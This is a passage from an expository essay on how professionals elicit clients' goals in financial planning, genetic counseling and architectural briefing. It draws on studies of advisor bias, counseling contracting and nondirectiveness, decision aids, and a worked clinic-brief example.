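When people doubled their list of goals, the topics hardly changed, and the goals they wrote at that step were the least abstract. After seeing the six components, people wrote more about affording a healthy lifestyle, giving back, hobbies and fulfilling work. In Morningstar's *How to use behavioural science to become a better investor*, Murphy recalls someone who began with "incidentals" and ended with not being a burden on their children.

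The new topics closely match the prompt, which makes the shift in topics less impressive. People wrote about health after reading "vitality" and about giving back after reading "meaning". Everyone saw the requests in the same order, so no comparison group received different headings or just more time. As with the MBA students' headings, a longer list may not be more complete. The survey does show that a written prompt can move people from pensions and mortgages to hobbies and health without an interviewer, but it doesn't show whether these goals matter more to them than the ones they wrote first.

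Morningstar's *How Advisors Can Create Financial Plans That Reflect What Investors Really Want* argues that knowing a client's deeper goals gives a planner more options. In one example, a client wants a beach house so that her family will have somewhere to gather, and a cheaper house on a lake might do just as well. Another client wants to retire early to volunteer, and could work part-time and start volunteering now instead of waiting 15 years. These suggestions are useful if the planner has understood the client. But the first client may also love the sea, and a planner who doesn't care for beaches could easily miss that.

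### Whose preferences the portfolio follows

Under CFP Board's rules, the next step is to analyze how well the client's current course and any alternatives would meet the goals she has selected. Records from Canada suggest that advisors' own habits often matter more than those goals. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) examined what predicted the share of each client's portfolio in stocks, using data on more than 10,000 advisors and their 800,000 clients at four financial institutions.

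The clients who reported the least risk tolerance had 40% in stocks on average, and those who reported the most had 80%. But individual portfolios varied widely around these averages. All the recorded client characteristics together, including age, income, occupation and investment horizon, explained only 12% of the differences in stock share. The identity of the advisor alone explained 22%, and the two combined explained 30%. Moving from an advisor at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th meant 20 percentage points more in stocks.

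To check whether cautious clients choose cautious advisors, Foerster and colleagues looked at clients who had to switch because their advisor had died, retired or resigned. Their portfolios moved from the mix common among the old advisor's clients toward the new advisor's mix, although nothing about the clients had prompted the change.

The records also lacked goals like Denise's, so some of the unexplained variation could be tailoring that the researchers couldn't see. *Retail Financial Advice* (2014), an earlier version by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, helps answer this objection. Among clients who had switched advisors, all lasting differences between clients, recorded or not, explained 30% of the variation in stock share, and adding the advisor to the analysis raised the figure to 45%. The paper also reports that, among advisors who invested at their own firm, the advisor's own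 portfolio was "far and away the strongest predictor" of how much risk their clients took.

These advisors mostly earned commissions from the funds their clients bought, and the data don't show which of them, if any, held a discovery interview. Stock share is also only one part of a plan, and Denise's goal might affect her insurance instead. The study is strong evidence that advisors impose a style on portfolios, but it can't show whether a good interview would stop them.

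### Ten identical clients

*Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compared human advisors with two language models by giving them the same ten invented clients. The humans were 190 private-bank advisors in Western Europe, who answered in late 2019 and early 2020. The models were GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, both now well behind the best models. For each client, the advisor or model chose one of seven portfolios, numbered from 1 (safest) to 7 (riskiest).

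The advisors also described their own investments and those of their real clients. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that advisors who held about 31 percentage points more in stocks had clients who held about five points more. Older and more experienced advisors projected their own choices onto clients less.

Advisors' own investments made little difference to most recommendations for the invented clients, but they did matter for the riskiest portfolios. The odds of recommending portfolio 6 or 7 rose by 31% with each one-standard-deviation increase in the riskiness of an advisor's own investments, and the odds of recommending portfolio 7 rose by 49%.

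Because the models have no savings of their own to project onto clients, Baeckström and Matkovskyy ran each model twice, once with only the client's case and once with a real advisor's profile added. The profile included the advisor's own investments, and they told the model to ignore it. GPT-4o showed no sign of copying the profile. Gemini did copy it, and for the same step up in the advisor's risk, its odds of choosing a riskier portfolio rose by a factor of between 1.24 and 5.6, depending on the cutoff used for "riskier". The highest figure is for portfolio 7, which Gemini seldom chose, so it probably rests on very few cases. The effect necessarily disappeared without the profile, because Gemini then had nothing to copy.

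| Who recommended | Average portfolio (1–7) | Spread (standard deviation) | Expected shortfall after 20 years, per 100,000 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human advisors | 3.68 | 1.58 | (benchmark) |
| GPT-4o, client's case only | 3.50 | 1.31 | 7,900 |
| GPT-4o, with advisor's profile | 2.81 | 1.24 | 37,800 |
| Gemini, client's case only | 2.53 | 1.02 | 48,700 |
| Gemini, with advisor's profile | 3.02 | 1.14 | 29,600 |

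The models were more cautious than the advisors in every condition, and they distinguished less between clients. A human advisor may nudge clients toward the advisor's own portfolio, but those clients can go to a different advisor, while everyone who uses the same model gets advice with the same tilt toward caution.

The figures in the last column are shortfalls only if the human average was right, which the experiment can't establish. The clients were invented, so they had no true goals to check against, and neither the advisors nor the models could ask them questions. For some clients, a safer portfolio may have been the better choice. The models also had to decide solely on the client's financial information, while the advisors could use the details about the client's life included in each case. That difference in instructions may explain some of the models' sameness.

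### In the advisors' defense

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) found that most advisors invest their own money just as they advise their clients to. They trade often, buy expensive funds, chase recent returns and diversify too little. Linnainmaa and colleagues conclude that advisors are not doing this just to persuade clients to do the same. They give bad advice because they believe it is good, rather than because it pays them best.

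Advisors may also help clients in ways that comparing portfolios can't show. The 2014 version of the Canadian study used a 2001 licensing change that made advisors scarcer everywhere except Quebec. Foerster and colleagues estimated from its effects that having an advisor raised the share of a household's financial assets in risky investments by 30 percentage points. If stocks earn six percentage points a year more than safe assets, that is worth about 1.8% a year, though the extra fees took most of it. The researchers suggest that advisors may calm people who would otherwise be too anxious to invest, and may help them set and meet savings goals. This is the closest thing here to evidence that a trusted human matters, but it is indirect because the study measured what people invested in, not whether they trusted their advisors.

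The problem is harder to detect when the advisor is acting in good faith. An advisor who believes that one portfolio suits nearly everybody has no conflict of interest to disclose, and may take whatever the client says as confirmation. CFP Board suggests that planners consider keeping a written record of the client's selected goals and their own analysis, but does not require them to show the client that record. Scott could go further and give Tania and Bonnie a page that lists each goal next to the part of the plan that serves it. They could then ask him what he would have recommended if they had never mentioned the condo.

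## Agreeing on goals in genetic counseling

People who hire a financial planner usually know roughly what a planner does. But many clients of genetic counselors had never heard of the profession until a doctor referred them, and it is hard to have goals for a meeting without knowing what it could offer.

Ruth, an invented client, is 41 and has a teenage daughter. Her sister, who has breast cancer, recently learned that she carries a harmful variant of the BRCA1 gene. Such variants greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and Ruth has about a one in two chance of carrying the same one. When the counselor asks what she hopes to get from the appointment, Ruth says her sister told her to come.

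A counselor could estimate Ruth's risk, explain the test, and go through what each possible result would mean. The counselor could also help Ruth work out whether she wants to know the result at all, or what to tell her daughter. Ruth is unlikely to bring up her daughter if she thinks the appointment is for a blood test.

For *Goals, benefits, and outcomes of genetic counseling*, Bernhardt, Biesecker and Mastromarino (2000) interviewed 19 former clients and consulted 16 counselors. Clients often recalled having few goals beforehand, because they did not know what the session would cover or how it would run. Few expected any actual counseling, which was a "welcome surprise" to those who received it. But some of these clients were looking back two or three years, and may have forgotten goals they had.

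For *In their own words*, Peifer, Zierhut and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 clients within about two weeks of their sessions. Most had arrived without a particular result in mind, and they described "takeaways" that took shape during the session or afterward. One woman who had worried about her daughter's cancer risk learned from the counselor that her son could be affected too. Another learned that she, her sister and her mother should all have ultrasound scans of the heart.

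These takeaways differ a little from forgotten goals. The first woman surely wanted her son to be healthy, but she couldn't have asked to discuss his risk because she didn't know he had one, and a reminder wouldn't have helped until somebody told her. In genetic counseling, explaining things is therefore part of finding out what a client wants. A counselor who asked for a full list of goals before explaining anything would get an incomplete one.

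### The four steps of contracting

Genetic counselors and their clients agree on the goals of a session in a conversation called contracting. In *Structuring Genetic Counseling Sessions*, McCarthy Veach (2018) compares skipping it to driving off on vacation with a friend and discovering half an hour later that one of you thinks you're going to Canada and the other thinks Florida. The council that accredits genetic counseling programs divides contracting into four steps.

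First, the counselor tells Ruth that they will go through her family history and discuss what a test could and could not show, and that she does not have to decide today.

Second, the counselor asks what Ruth expects, what she already knows and what worries her. McCarthy Veach suggests asking, "What was your doctor able to tell you about your appointment today?" The counselor should also find out how much the client wants to know. Andrighetti and colleagues (2016) surveyed parents of children with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who recommended asking families whether they want to know the odds of the disorder recurring or only how and why it happens. When a couple attends, the counselor has to ask both partners. One counselor described listening to a pregnant woman list her topics, then turning to the father and asking, "Do you have the same agenda, or is yours a little bit different?"

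Third, the counselor uses the answers to propose an agenda and checks that the client agrees with it. If Ruth has mentioned her daughter twice, they might start with what a positive result would mean for her daughter. The textbook advises taking the most pressing concern first when possible, even if the counselor usually begins by explaining genes.

Fourth, the counselor keeps revising the agenda. *The impact of language discordance* (Burton, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Borle and colleagues of genetic counseling for psychiatric disorders. After the opening agreement, almost 20% of clients in that study changed their minds about what they hoped to discuss. A counselor who agrees on the agenda only at the start, or relies only on an intake form that the client fills in at home, will miss those changes.

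### Turning a worry into a goal

Clients often describe a problem when the counselor asks for a goal. One client in the textbook says, "I don't want to make the wrong decision." No counselor can promise to prevent that, because a careful decision may still turn out badly. McCarthy Veach suggests restating the client's worry as a wish to learn about the genetic risks, weigh the options and decide based on what she learns. The client can do all of this and will know when she has done it.

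The restatement also adds genetic risks, which the client never mentioned. She may be afraid that her husband will blame her, in which case more facts won't help much. The counselor adds more in another of the textbook's examples, where a woman says she is afraid of getting breast cancer because her mother had it. The counselor restates this as a wish for a genetic evaluation to find out whether she has an increased inherited risk, which turns a fear into a request for the service the clinic provides. That may be what the woman wants, but an anxious client in an unfamiliar setting may agree to any sensible-sounding summary, so the counselor should offer it as a guess and make it easy to correct.

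Some goals are impossible as stated. Parents may want to know for certain that their child is healthy, which no test can tell them. In a harder case, a tearful woman who had wanted her pregnancy says, "I want to feel good about my decision to terminate my pregnancy." The counselor wonders aloud whether she could ever feel good about it, and suggests that she may want to feel confident that she made the best decision possible with the information they had. Disputing a client's words like this is a form of confrontation. *Responding to Patient Cues* (McCarthy Veach, 2018), another chapter of the same textbook, says counselors should use confrontation sparingly. Here it spares the woman from judging herself by a standard she would probably fail to meet. The textbook quotes an anonymous account by a mother who ended a pregnancy because of several serious abnormalities. She wrote that she and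 her husband did not feel they had made the wrong decision, but "we are not entirely sure we made the right one ..."

Sometimes the goal a client states is someone else's. She may say that her doctor wants her to have the test, or that her parents want her to end the pregnancy. The counselor can acknowledge that the client would rather not be there and ask whether anything in the session might still be useful to her. Ruth might answer that she wants the test for her daughter's sake, or that she needs a way to tell her sister no. The counselor shouldn't assume that a goal isn't the client's own just because it involves a relative, since a genetic result also affects the family, and some clients care more about family harmony than about deciding for themselves.

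Clients can also put off naming a goal. The textbook suggests saying, "Don't feel that you have to come up with something right now." The counselor then starts with something else, such as the family history, and invites the client to mention goals as she thinks of them. This is nearly the opposite of what worked with the MBA students, who listed more goals when researchers told them they had probably missed half and should keep trying. But those students already knew their decision well. Ruth might invent goals to be polite if the counselor pushed her for them in the first five minutes.

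Waiting is also risky, because a client may be using the delay to avoid the subject. A mother might hesitate to have her second child tested for fragile X syndrome, an inherited cause of intellectual disability, because she feels responsible for passing it to her first. The counselor could give her a few days to think, or gently ask whether guilt is making the decision harder. The textbook recommends both, and choosing between them takes judgment. These replies are teaching examples, supported mostly by clinical experience.

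### How often counselors misread the client

The textbook does summarize one study, in which Michie and colleagues (1998) compared clients' main concerns with what their counselors thought those concerns were. Counselors were sometimes wrong, and in those cases they were more likely than clients to think the main concern was getting information or learning about risk. When counselor and client agreed, sessions dealt more with emotional issues and clients were more satisfied with the information they received. This doesn't prove that better understanding caused the satisfaction, because clients who speak openly may be easier to understand and also more easily satisfied.

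This finding can be true even though many clients told Peifer and colleagues in 2026 that they valued information more than counseling. One said that she didn't need to talk about her feelings because "what we really needed was the information." If most clients come mainly for information, a counselor who always assumes so will usually be right but will misjudge the clients who want something else. Peifer and colleagues also think their sample may lean toward people who like information. The clients had agreed to let researchers record their sessions, and 23 of the 25 sessions took place before any test, when there was no bad news to absorb.

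Studies of genetic counseling sessions suggest how counselors come to miss emotional concerns. *Coming Full Circle* (McCarthy Veach, Bartels and LeRoy, 2007) reviews several. Ellington and colleagues analyzed 167 sessions that three counselors held before BRCA1 tests, and concluded that the sessions were mainly educational. Roter and colleagues (2006) had 152 counselors hold sessions with actors playing clients, and found two teaching styles and two counseling styles. So what a client gets to talk about may depend partly on which counselor she sees.

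Duric and colleagues (2003) looked for emotional cues in transcripts of breast cancer counseling sessions with 111 Australian women. Sixty-four of the transcripts contained at least one, and the professionals were more likely to respond with empathy when the emotion was intense. Women who received more empathy also gave more cues, and their depressive symptoms fell slightly more afterward. Empathy may have encouraged women to say more, or saying more may have drawn more empathy. Either way, a client who only hints at a worry is less likely to get a response that would help her say it.

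Burton and colleagues asked 45 American counselors to recall their most recent session with a professional language interpreter and their most recent session without one. The counselors rated themselves from 1 to 5 on five parts of contracting: eliciting the client's expectations, knowledge and concerns, building a shared agenda, and changing it during the session. Their totals averaged 21.0 out of 25 with an interpreter and 23.3 without, and all five ratings were lower with an interpreter.

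Counselors who described the conversation as more interactive also thought their contracting had gone better, and counselors who trusted the interpreter found the conversation more interactive. However, each counselor gave all the ratings for their own session, so a general feeling that it had gone well would produce the same pattern. Nobody asked the clients or the interpreters. Burton and colleagues cite firmer evidence from Ault and colleagues, who compared audio recordings and found that sessions with interpreters lasted about as long as those without but contained fewer words. Sessions with interpreters also began with more fact-gathering and had less of the seemingly unnecessary talk that draws out a client's story.

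This matters for what an AI could copy from counselors. A counselor working through an interpreter can still ask every question on her list, but she and the client have less room for remarks between questions, when the client may mention a goal. We can't tell from the study whether this loss comes from the shortage of time, the awkward pace or the presence of a third person.

### The rule against steering

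Suppose Ruth says she would rather not know whether she carries a harmful BRCA1 variant. Her counselor may think this is a mistake, because women who know they carry one can have extra screening or preventive surgery. But under the rule of nondirectiveness, a counselor helps clients decide without steering them to a choice, so she should not push Ruth to find out.

According to *Attitudes Towards Non-directiveness Among Medical Geneticists in Germany and Switzerland*, geneticists adopted nondirectiveness partly to distance themselves from eugenics, the attempt in the first half of the 20th century to control who had children. They also wanted to move away from a style of medicine in which doctors were assumed to know best. The principle also appears in Swiss law.

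The other root is psychotherapy. In the early 1970s, Joan Marks was working at Sarah Lawrence College, home of the first training program for genetic counselors. As McCarthy Veach and colleagues recount, she saw that counselors were passing on medical facts and carefully avoiding emotions. She added counseling classes to the program and drew on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who wanted therapists to show empathy and accept clients without judgment. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* explains that, for Rogers, a directive counselor defines the problem and offers solutions, while a nondirective one lets the client define the problem and her goals and works with her to reach them.

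Nondirectiveness in that original sense was a way of eliciting goals. Many people later understood it more narrowly, as a ban on giving opinions. A counselor can obey the ban by laying out the facts and saying nothing more, but that does little to help a client who doesn't yet know what she wants.

Genetic counselors endorse nondirectiveness more than they practice it. In a survey of 383 counselors by Bartels and colleagues (1997), 96% called nondirectiveness important, but close to three quarters said they were sometimes directive, especially in guiding clients toward information relevant to a decision about testing. Such guidance seems fairly harmless. A more worrying result comes from Matloff (1994), who surveyed 122 counselors about prenatal sessions and found that half did not tell clients about every possible option, which limits clients' choices even if the counselor expresses no opinion.

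Mentioning every option can also feel like pressure. When McCarthy Veach and others interviewed former prenatal clients in 1999, some were unhappy because the counselor had insisted on presenting termination after the client had ruled it out. The counselors may have thought they were being neutral, but to these clients they were reopening a settled question. McCarthy Veach concludes that counselors don't always have to go into detail about every option. This advice is easier to apply if contracting has already established what a client has ruled out and why.

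Critics have even questioned whether anyone can be fully nondirective. A professional and a frightened client are not equals, and how a counselor words a risk can steer the decision, much as the wording of questions about money and safety changed people's answers in the preference experiments. The counselor Jon Weil called the principle a "historic relic," and Shugar and Shuman (2021), in *Actively Engaging with Patients in Decision-Making*, agree that it is too narrow. They prefer shared decision-making, in which the professional educates, supports and guides clients toward choices that fit their values.

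The old worry behind the rule remains, though. In *Applying and assessing the PEERS model on genetic counseling training in China*, trainees who role-played both sides felt that guidance was crucial when they were clients but were reluctant to give any when they were professionals. One participant admitted that clinicians openly steer parents in real sessions, because families of children with disabilities get too little public support, and gave the example of asking, "Why would you like to rear such a child." The clinicians may sincerely have the family's future in mind, but the question will make it hard for parents to say that they want the child.

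### "What would you do?"

Clients often ask the counselor to break the rule. Balcom and colleagues (2013) interviewed prenatal counselors and found that "What would you do in my situation?" was the personal question clients asked most often. In *'It's a nightmare'*, German and Swiss experts describe the same request from parents deciding whether to have their child's whole genome sequenced. Some of the experts never answer. Others answer when the parents seem very helpless, and some tell them what other parents chose.

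There are reasonable arguments for each policy. A client who asks has invited an opinion, and refusing to give one can seem cold or evasive. But the counselor will not have to live with the result, and her answer reflects her own values. If Ruth's counselor says she would have the test, Ruth learns about the counselor's attitude to risk but not about her own. The answer may also end the conversation just when Ruth's question has shown that she is unsure.

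In *Genetic counselor and proxy patient perceptions of genetic counselor responses*, Greve, McCarthy Veach and colleagues (2019) asked 147 counselors and 201 women from the general public to rate a counselor's possible replies to a patient. In the scenario, Katie is pregnant and considering amniocentesis, in which a doctor draws fluid from around the fetus to test for chromosome disorders, with some risk of miscarriage. She hesitates and asks the counselor, "What would you do if you were me?" The researchers randomly assigned each participant either ten replies in which the counselor disclosed something or ten in which she did not. Participants rated each reply from 1 (unskillful) to 6 (skillful). These are six of the 20 replies.

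| The counselor's reply | Women's average rating | Counselors' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| It's a tough decision, so let's talk about the issues on your mind | 4.98 | 4.99 |
| I would do what you're doing, and think about the reasons on both sides | 4.68 | 4.45 |
| Let's go over some of the options again | 4.03 | 1.84 |
| I'm not sure, but from what you've told me I would have the amniocentesis | 3.40 | 1.59 |
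| Other patients in this situation have chosen to have it | 2.85 | 1.42 |
| It's a difficult question, and I can't say what I would do | 2.10 | 1.79 |

In the best-rated reply, the counselor gives no opinion. The second-best reply in the table sounds like an answer but doesn't reveal a choice either. Both keep the conversation on Katie's reasons, so they help elicit her goals as well as being polite. The women liked the flat refusal least, even less than the outright recommendation. This suggests that whether the counselor answers matters less than whether the client gets any help with her decision.

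Counselors and the public disagreed most about going over the options again. Counselors may have seen this as avoiding Katie's feelings, while the women may have found it useful. A counselor who relies only on her profession's idea of good practice could therefore withhold something a client would welcome.

The participants read the replies on a screen, so the differences between the replies come from the wording, and a program could easily copy the best one. But the participants were imagining a human counselor, and most of the women were not facing the decision. Asking "What would you do?" may also mean something different when the listener is a person, because a counselor may have faced a similar choice. In *Is self-disclosure part of the genetic counselor's clinical role?*, Thomas, McCarthy Veach and LeRoy interviewed 11 counselors who had received genetic services themselves. All of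 them told clients something about their own lives, though not all mentioned having received those services.

### Reciprocal engagement

By 2003, many counselors thought the profession needed an account of what counselors do, not just a rule about what to avoid. McCarthy Veach and colleagues organized a meeting of 23 directors or representatives from 20 graduate programs in North America to describe one. The meeting produced the reciprocal-engagement model, which combines two older views of genetic counseling. One is that it is teaching, because people come for information. The other is that it is counseling, because people come for different reasons, including support or relief from guilt, and need to feel more in control.

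The model centers on genetic information but also gives weight to the client's emotions and her relationship with the counselor. McCarthy Veach explains that it separates process goals from outcome goals. Process goals, such as building trust, are mainly the counselor's responsibility, and she need not say them aloud. Outcome goals, such as deciding about a test, differ from client to client, so the counselor and client set them together through contracting. No one could give Ruth's counselor a correct list of Ruth's outcome goals before the session.

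A later paper, *Elaboration of the Reciprocal-Engagement Model of Genetic Counseling Practice* (2017), sorts 337 things that counselors do into 15 groups and compares them with counselors' own examples of successful and unsuccessful sessions. In the successful sessions, counselors most often gave information and used psychological and social skills. The unsuccessful sessions most often lacked information and a working alliance, meaning the bond between client and counselor and their agreement on goals and tasks. Since counselors supplied the examples, this shows what they believe makes a session fail, and clients might give other reasons.

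Clients differ in the relationship they want with a counselor. One woman told Peifer and colleagues that a caring manner was often more important to her than the information, because it made her comfortable enough to ask about anything she didn't understand. Another client appreciated empathy but was not looking for "an emotional attachment" with a professional. Peifer and colleagues point out that professionals designed most of the field's models and measures, and that clients in an earlier survey did not prioritize psychological adaptation, an outcome researchers had emphasized. They recommend that counselors assess each client's needs for information and support throughout the session.

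The newer approaches don't settle when a counselor may try to persuade a client. *Motivational interviewing for genetic counseling* proposes treating persuasive conversations differently from those in which the right choice depends on the client's preferences. Motivational interviewing is a way of helping people find their own reasons to change. In the textbook's version of one case, a man at high risk of colon cancer avoids colonoscopies because they are unpleasant, and the counselor helps him see that early detection could let him watch his children grow up. She is steering him, but toward something he presumably already wants, and the medical benefit is clear.

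Testing for an untreatable disease is different, because a well-informed person could reasonably choose or decline it. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* defends nondirectiveness in such cases, arguing that the decision will affect the client profoundly and the counselor little. Ruth's case falls between the two. Screening and surgery could protect her, but surgery has serious drawbacks, and her counselor would have to know how Ruth feels about them before claiming to push her toward Ruth's own goal.

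### What decision aids achieve

A decision aid does part of this work on paper or on a screen. It states the decision, describes the options and their benefits and harms, and helps people work out how much each feature matters to them. In a typical values-clarification exercise, Ruth might rate how important it is to know her risk, avoid surgery, and have something definite to tell her daughter, and then see which option her ratings favor.

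Researchers have tested decision aids far more thoroughly than contracting. The latest review from Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence, is *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024). It compares decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing, across 209 randomized trials covering 107,698 participants and 71 decisions.

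| Outcome | Effect of decision aids compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Making an informed choice that matches one's values | 1.75 times as likely |
| Having an accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely |
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher out of 100 |
| Indecision about personal values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference |

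If 20 out of 100 people receiving usual care made an informed choice that matched their values, a factor of 1.75 would raise that number to 35. This result rests on 21 trials, and the reviewers have only moderate confidence in it, but they have high confidence in the other results. The aids added little time to consultations, which were no longer when people used the aid beforehand and about a minute and a half longer when they used it with the clinician.

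The first row of the table is weaker evidence that aids help people act on their goals than it appears, because it combines being informed with choosing in line with one's values. Some of the gain may come from knowing more. The trials also tested whole decision aids, so we can't tell from the pooled results how much the values exercise adds to the facts. If people partly construct their preferences as they answer, an exercise could also shape the values that researchers then compare with the choice. The lack of any clear effect on regret is another reason for caution, although regret also depends on how things turn out.

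The most common decisions in the review concerned heart treatments, cancer screening and cancer treatment. These decisions are similar enough between people that designers can list the main considerations in advance. Since a decision aid can work without a counselor in the room, its benefits seem to come largely from the information and questions it contains. But it starts from a decision that somebody has already defined. An aid about BRCA1 testing could help Ruth weigh knowing against not knowing. The argument with her sister would not come up unless the designers had thought to include a question about who wanted the test.

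## The brief and the first drawings in architecture

Ruth's options, taking the test or declining it, exist before she meets her counselor. An architect's client often has only a plot of land, a sum of money and a feeling that the present building doesn't work, with no options to compare until somebody invents them. The architect can question the client thoroughly before drawing anything, or draw something early and learn from the client's reaction.

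The American Institute of Architects' standard contracts make the owner responsible for the brief, according to the Whole Building Design Guide, an online reference for the building industry. Some owners lack the expertise to write one and hire a consultant. The briefs that architects receive vary enormously. In *A problem well stated*, an article in the institute's best-practice collection, Lough writes that a developer might ask for a luxury high-rise in little more than a paragraph, while a law firm looking for new offices might hand over a small book. Lough thinks most projects lack a good enough statement of the problem, and wants one written before design begins or very soon afterward.

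### Asking before drawing

The architect William Peña spent his career making the case for asking first. He wrote the first edition of his method in 1969, and by 1973 the organization behind the American licensing exam was using it as the basis for one section. Peña and Parshall (2012), in *Problem Seeking*, the fifth edition, call this work programming, which here means preparing a brief and has nothing to do with computers. It has five steps:

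1. Establish goals.
2. Collect and analyze facts.
3. Uncover and test concepts.
4. Determine needs.
5. State the problem.

At each step the programmer looks at function (what people will do in the building), form (the site and what the place will be like), economy (the cost of building and running it) and time (the schedule and later changes).

Leonard, an invented client, runs a small-town clinic with six doctors. Its lease ends in three years, and it has $3 million for a new building. When the programmer asks what he wants, he says "more space." After the five steps, he and the programmer might have filled in this table.

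| | Function | Form | Economy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Patients get an appointment within two days | It doesn't feel like a hospital | Spend no more than $3 million | Open before the lease ends |
| Facts | Six doctors see 100 patients a day | The lot is beside a noisy road | Similar clinics cost $400 per square foot | Patient numbers grow 3% a year |
| Concepts | Counseling patients avoid the waiting room | Quiet rooms face away from the road | Some rooms serve two purposes | One side stays free for an extension |
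| Needs | A list of rooms and sizes | A level of quality | An estimate to check against the budget | A schedule |
| Problem | Some patients must come and go unseen | A noisy site must feel calm inside | People want more rooms than the clinic can afford | The clinic must be able to grow without closing |

The first row takes the most conversation. "More space" is a means goal, and Leonard gets to the end behind it only when the programmer asks what goes wrong in the present building. He says patients wait nine days for an appointment. WBDG suggests questions for each kind of goal, such as what psychological effect the building should have, how the owner weighs construction costs against running costs, and what changes to expect over the next 5 to 20 years. The four considerations work much like the headings Bond and colleagues gave MBA students, and may likewise lengthen a client's list without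 making it more complete.

Asking clients only about problems also misses what they already like. WHYY's *Franck (Ha!) talk on the architect-client relationship* reports a lecture in which the speaker described architects who asked their clients what they liked best about their current home, not what they wanted to change. A couple asked only about problems may never mention the morning sun in their kitchen, and then lose it.

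In the second step, the programmer looks for facts relevant to the goals. WBDG recommends measuring the client's existing rooms, because people can relate to what they already have. Leonard can't picture 700 square feet, but he can say whether he needs a waiting room 50% larger than his current one.

A concept is a general way of reaching a goal, such as keeping two groups of patients apart. The programmer can record it in a bubble diagram, with a circle for each activity and lines between those that should be close together, without deciding the shape of any room. WBDG, which calls concepts "strategies," adds that a goal with no strategy either isn't very important or needs more discussion.

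In the last step, the programmer and the designer write a short statement of the problem together. Peña and Parshall don't want anyone to sketch until the information is in. They compare a designer who can't wait to a tailor who cuts the cloth before measuring the customer. They also prefer to give programming and design to different people, because they think analysis and invention take different kinds of mind. Their evidence is about 60 years of professional experience, but it doesn't include a comparison with similar projects whose architects sketched from the start.

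### A clinic that costs too much

Everyone at Leonard's clinic has asked for something reasonable. The programmer adds it up.

| Room | Net area (square feet) |
|---|---|
| 12 exam rooms of 110 | 1,320 |
| 6 private offices for doctors, of 120 | 720 |
| Waiting room and reception | 700 |
| Classroom for patients with diabetes | 700 |
| Laboratory and medication room | 400 |
| 3 counseling rooms of 120 | 360 |
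| Staff room | 300 |
| Total | 4,500 |

Net area counts only the rooms themselves. The building also needs corridors, walls, toilets and space for machinery. If the rooms make up 60% of the whole, the gross area will be:

4,500 / 0.60 = 7,500 square feet

At $400 per square foot, construction would cost $3 million, exactly what Leonard has. But he must also pay for the architect, furniture, equipment, soil tests and a reserve for surprises. If these add 25%, the project would cost $3.75 million.

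Leonard can build less, build more cheaply, or do some of both. To keep every room, he would have to get construction down to $320 per square foot. If he keeps the quality, he can afford 6,000 square feet gross, or 3,600 net, so he would have to cut 900 square feet of rooms.

The programmer then has to separate wants from needs, which Peña and Parshall consider central to the job. Their techniques include wall displays and work sessions with the people who will use the building. For a wall display, the programmer might cut out a paper rectangle for every room, all to the same scale, try to pin them inside an outline of the space the clinic can afford, and find that a fifth of the paper doesn't fit.

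In separate interviews, the doctors had asked for private offices and the nurses for a classroom, and Leonard had said yes to both. With the paper in front of them, both groups can see that each request takes up space the other wants. The programmer asks what the offices are for. The doctors say they write up their notes there and sometimes phone patients in private. They could write the notes in a shared workroom of 520 square feet and make the calls from a counseling room. The nurses need somewhere to teach on Tuesday evenings, and they could use the waiting room, which is empty then. These two changes save exactly 900 square feet, and everyone can still do what they needed the rooms for.

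Real sessions rarely end so neatly. The doctors may also want offices as a mark of seniority, which they are unlikely to admit in front of the nurses, and a nurse may not want to argue with a doctor she works for. WBDG suggests a committee that represents every group and agrees in advance how to make decisions, but its members will still know who outranks whom. Private interviews before the session would help. An outsider might also help, because Leonard has to keep the doctors happy and an outsider can more easily ask them why they need offices.

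Even so, much of the benefit comes from seeing the total at the bottom of the list, which a spreadsheet could also show. The clinic's staff have to choose because the rooms they asked for don't fit, unlike the patients in the end-of-life survey, who could give top marks to everything.

### Why architects ask again

A brief should give a designer enough to start work, but architects complain about the briefs they get. When Heintz and Overgaard, in *From Program to Design, How Architects' Use Briefing Documents*, asked one architect what architects do with briefs, he mimed throwing the document over his shoulder. Bogers, van Meel and van der Voordt (2008), in *Architects about briefing*, heard milder complaints from 18 Dutch architects, many of whom said that briefs were often too long and too detailed, and not always clear, consistent or complete. This fits with Lough's complaint that owners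 say too little about the problem, because a brief can specify the hardware on every door and still leave out why the client wants to move.

Heintz and Overgaard drew on interviews with six architects. Two Dutch architects and a British one talked about their work in general, and three Danes talked about the brief for a particular sports hall. Architects commonly repeated much of the work behind a brief by interviewing the client and users again and visiting similar buildings. One of the Dutch architects wanted to learn what clients had "in their unconsciousness," which he thought no list of functions and areas could supply. The British architect avoided long discussions with clients and had his staff ask for the information he needed.

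Heintz and Overgaard suggest that the second round of interviews may also help build a relationship. Some firms aim for this from the start. Archimania, profiled in Architect Magazine's *Bonding With the Client, Before Starting on a Design*, likes to begin with a session about the client's business, without discussing the building. If architects repeat the interviews mainly to win trust, they will keep doing so even with a better document.

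The sports hall offers a partial test. Overgaard and his colleagues wrote a brief that left some room sizes open and added short essays, descriptions of activities and quotations from people who used such halls. A father described spending Sundays on hard benches, smelling French fries and waiting for his daughter's next handball match. The three Danish architects had used this brief in a design competition that severely limited their contact with the client. One said of the quotations, "You could almost hear them speak," and all three found the additions helpful.

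So a written brief can give architects some of what they usually look for in person, though the evidence is thin. Heintz and Overgaard acknowledge that architects might flatter consultants with influence over who gets the next commission, and they did not compare the designs with ones that started from an ordinary brief. They also conclude that architects will always have to summarize, diagram and redraw even a good brief for themselves, because this is how they begin to design.

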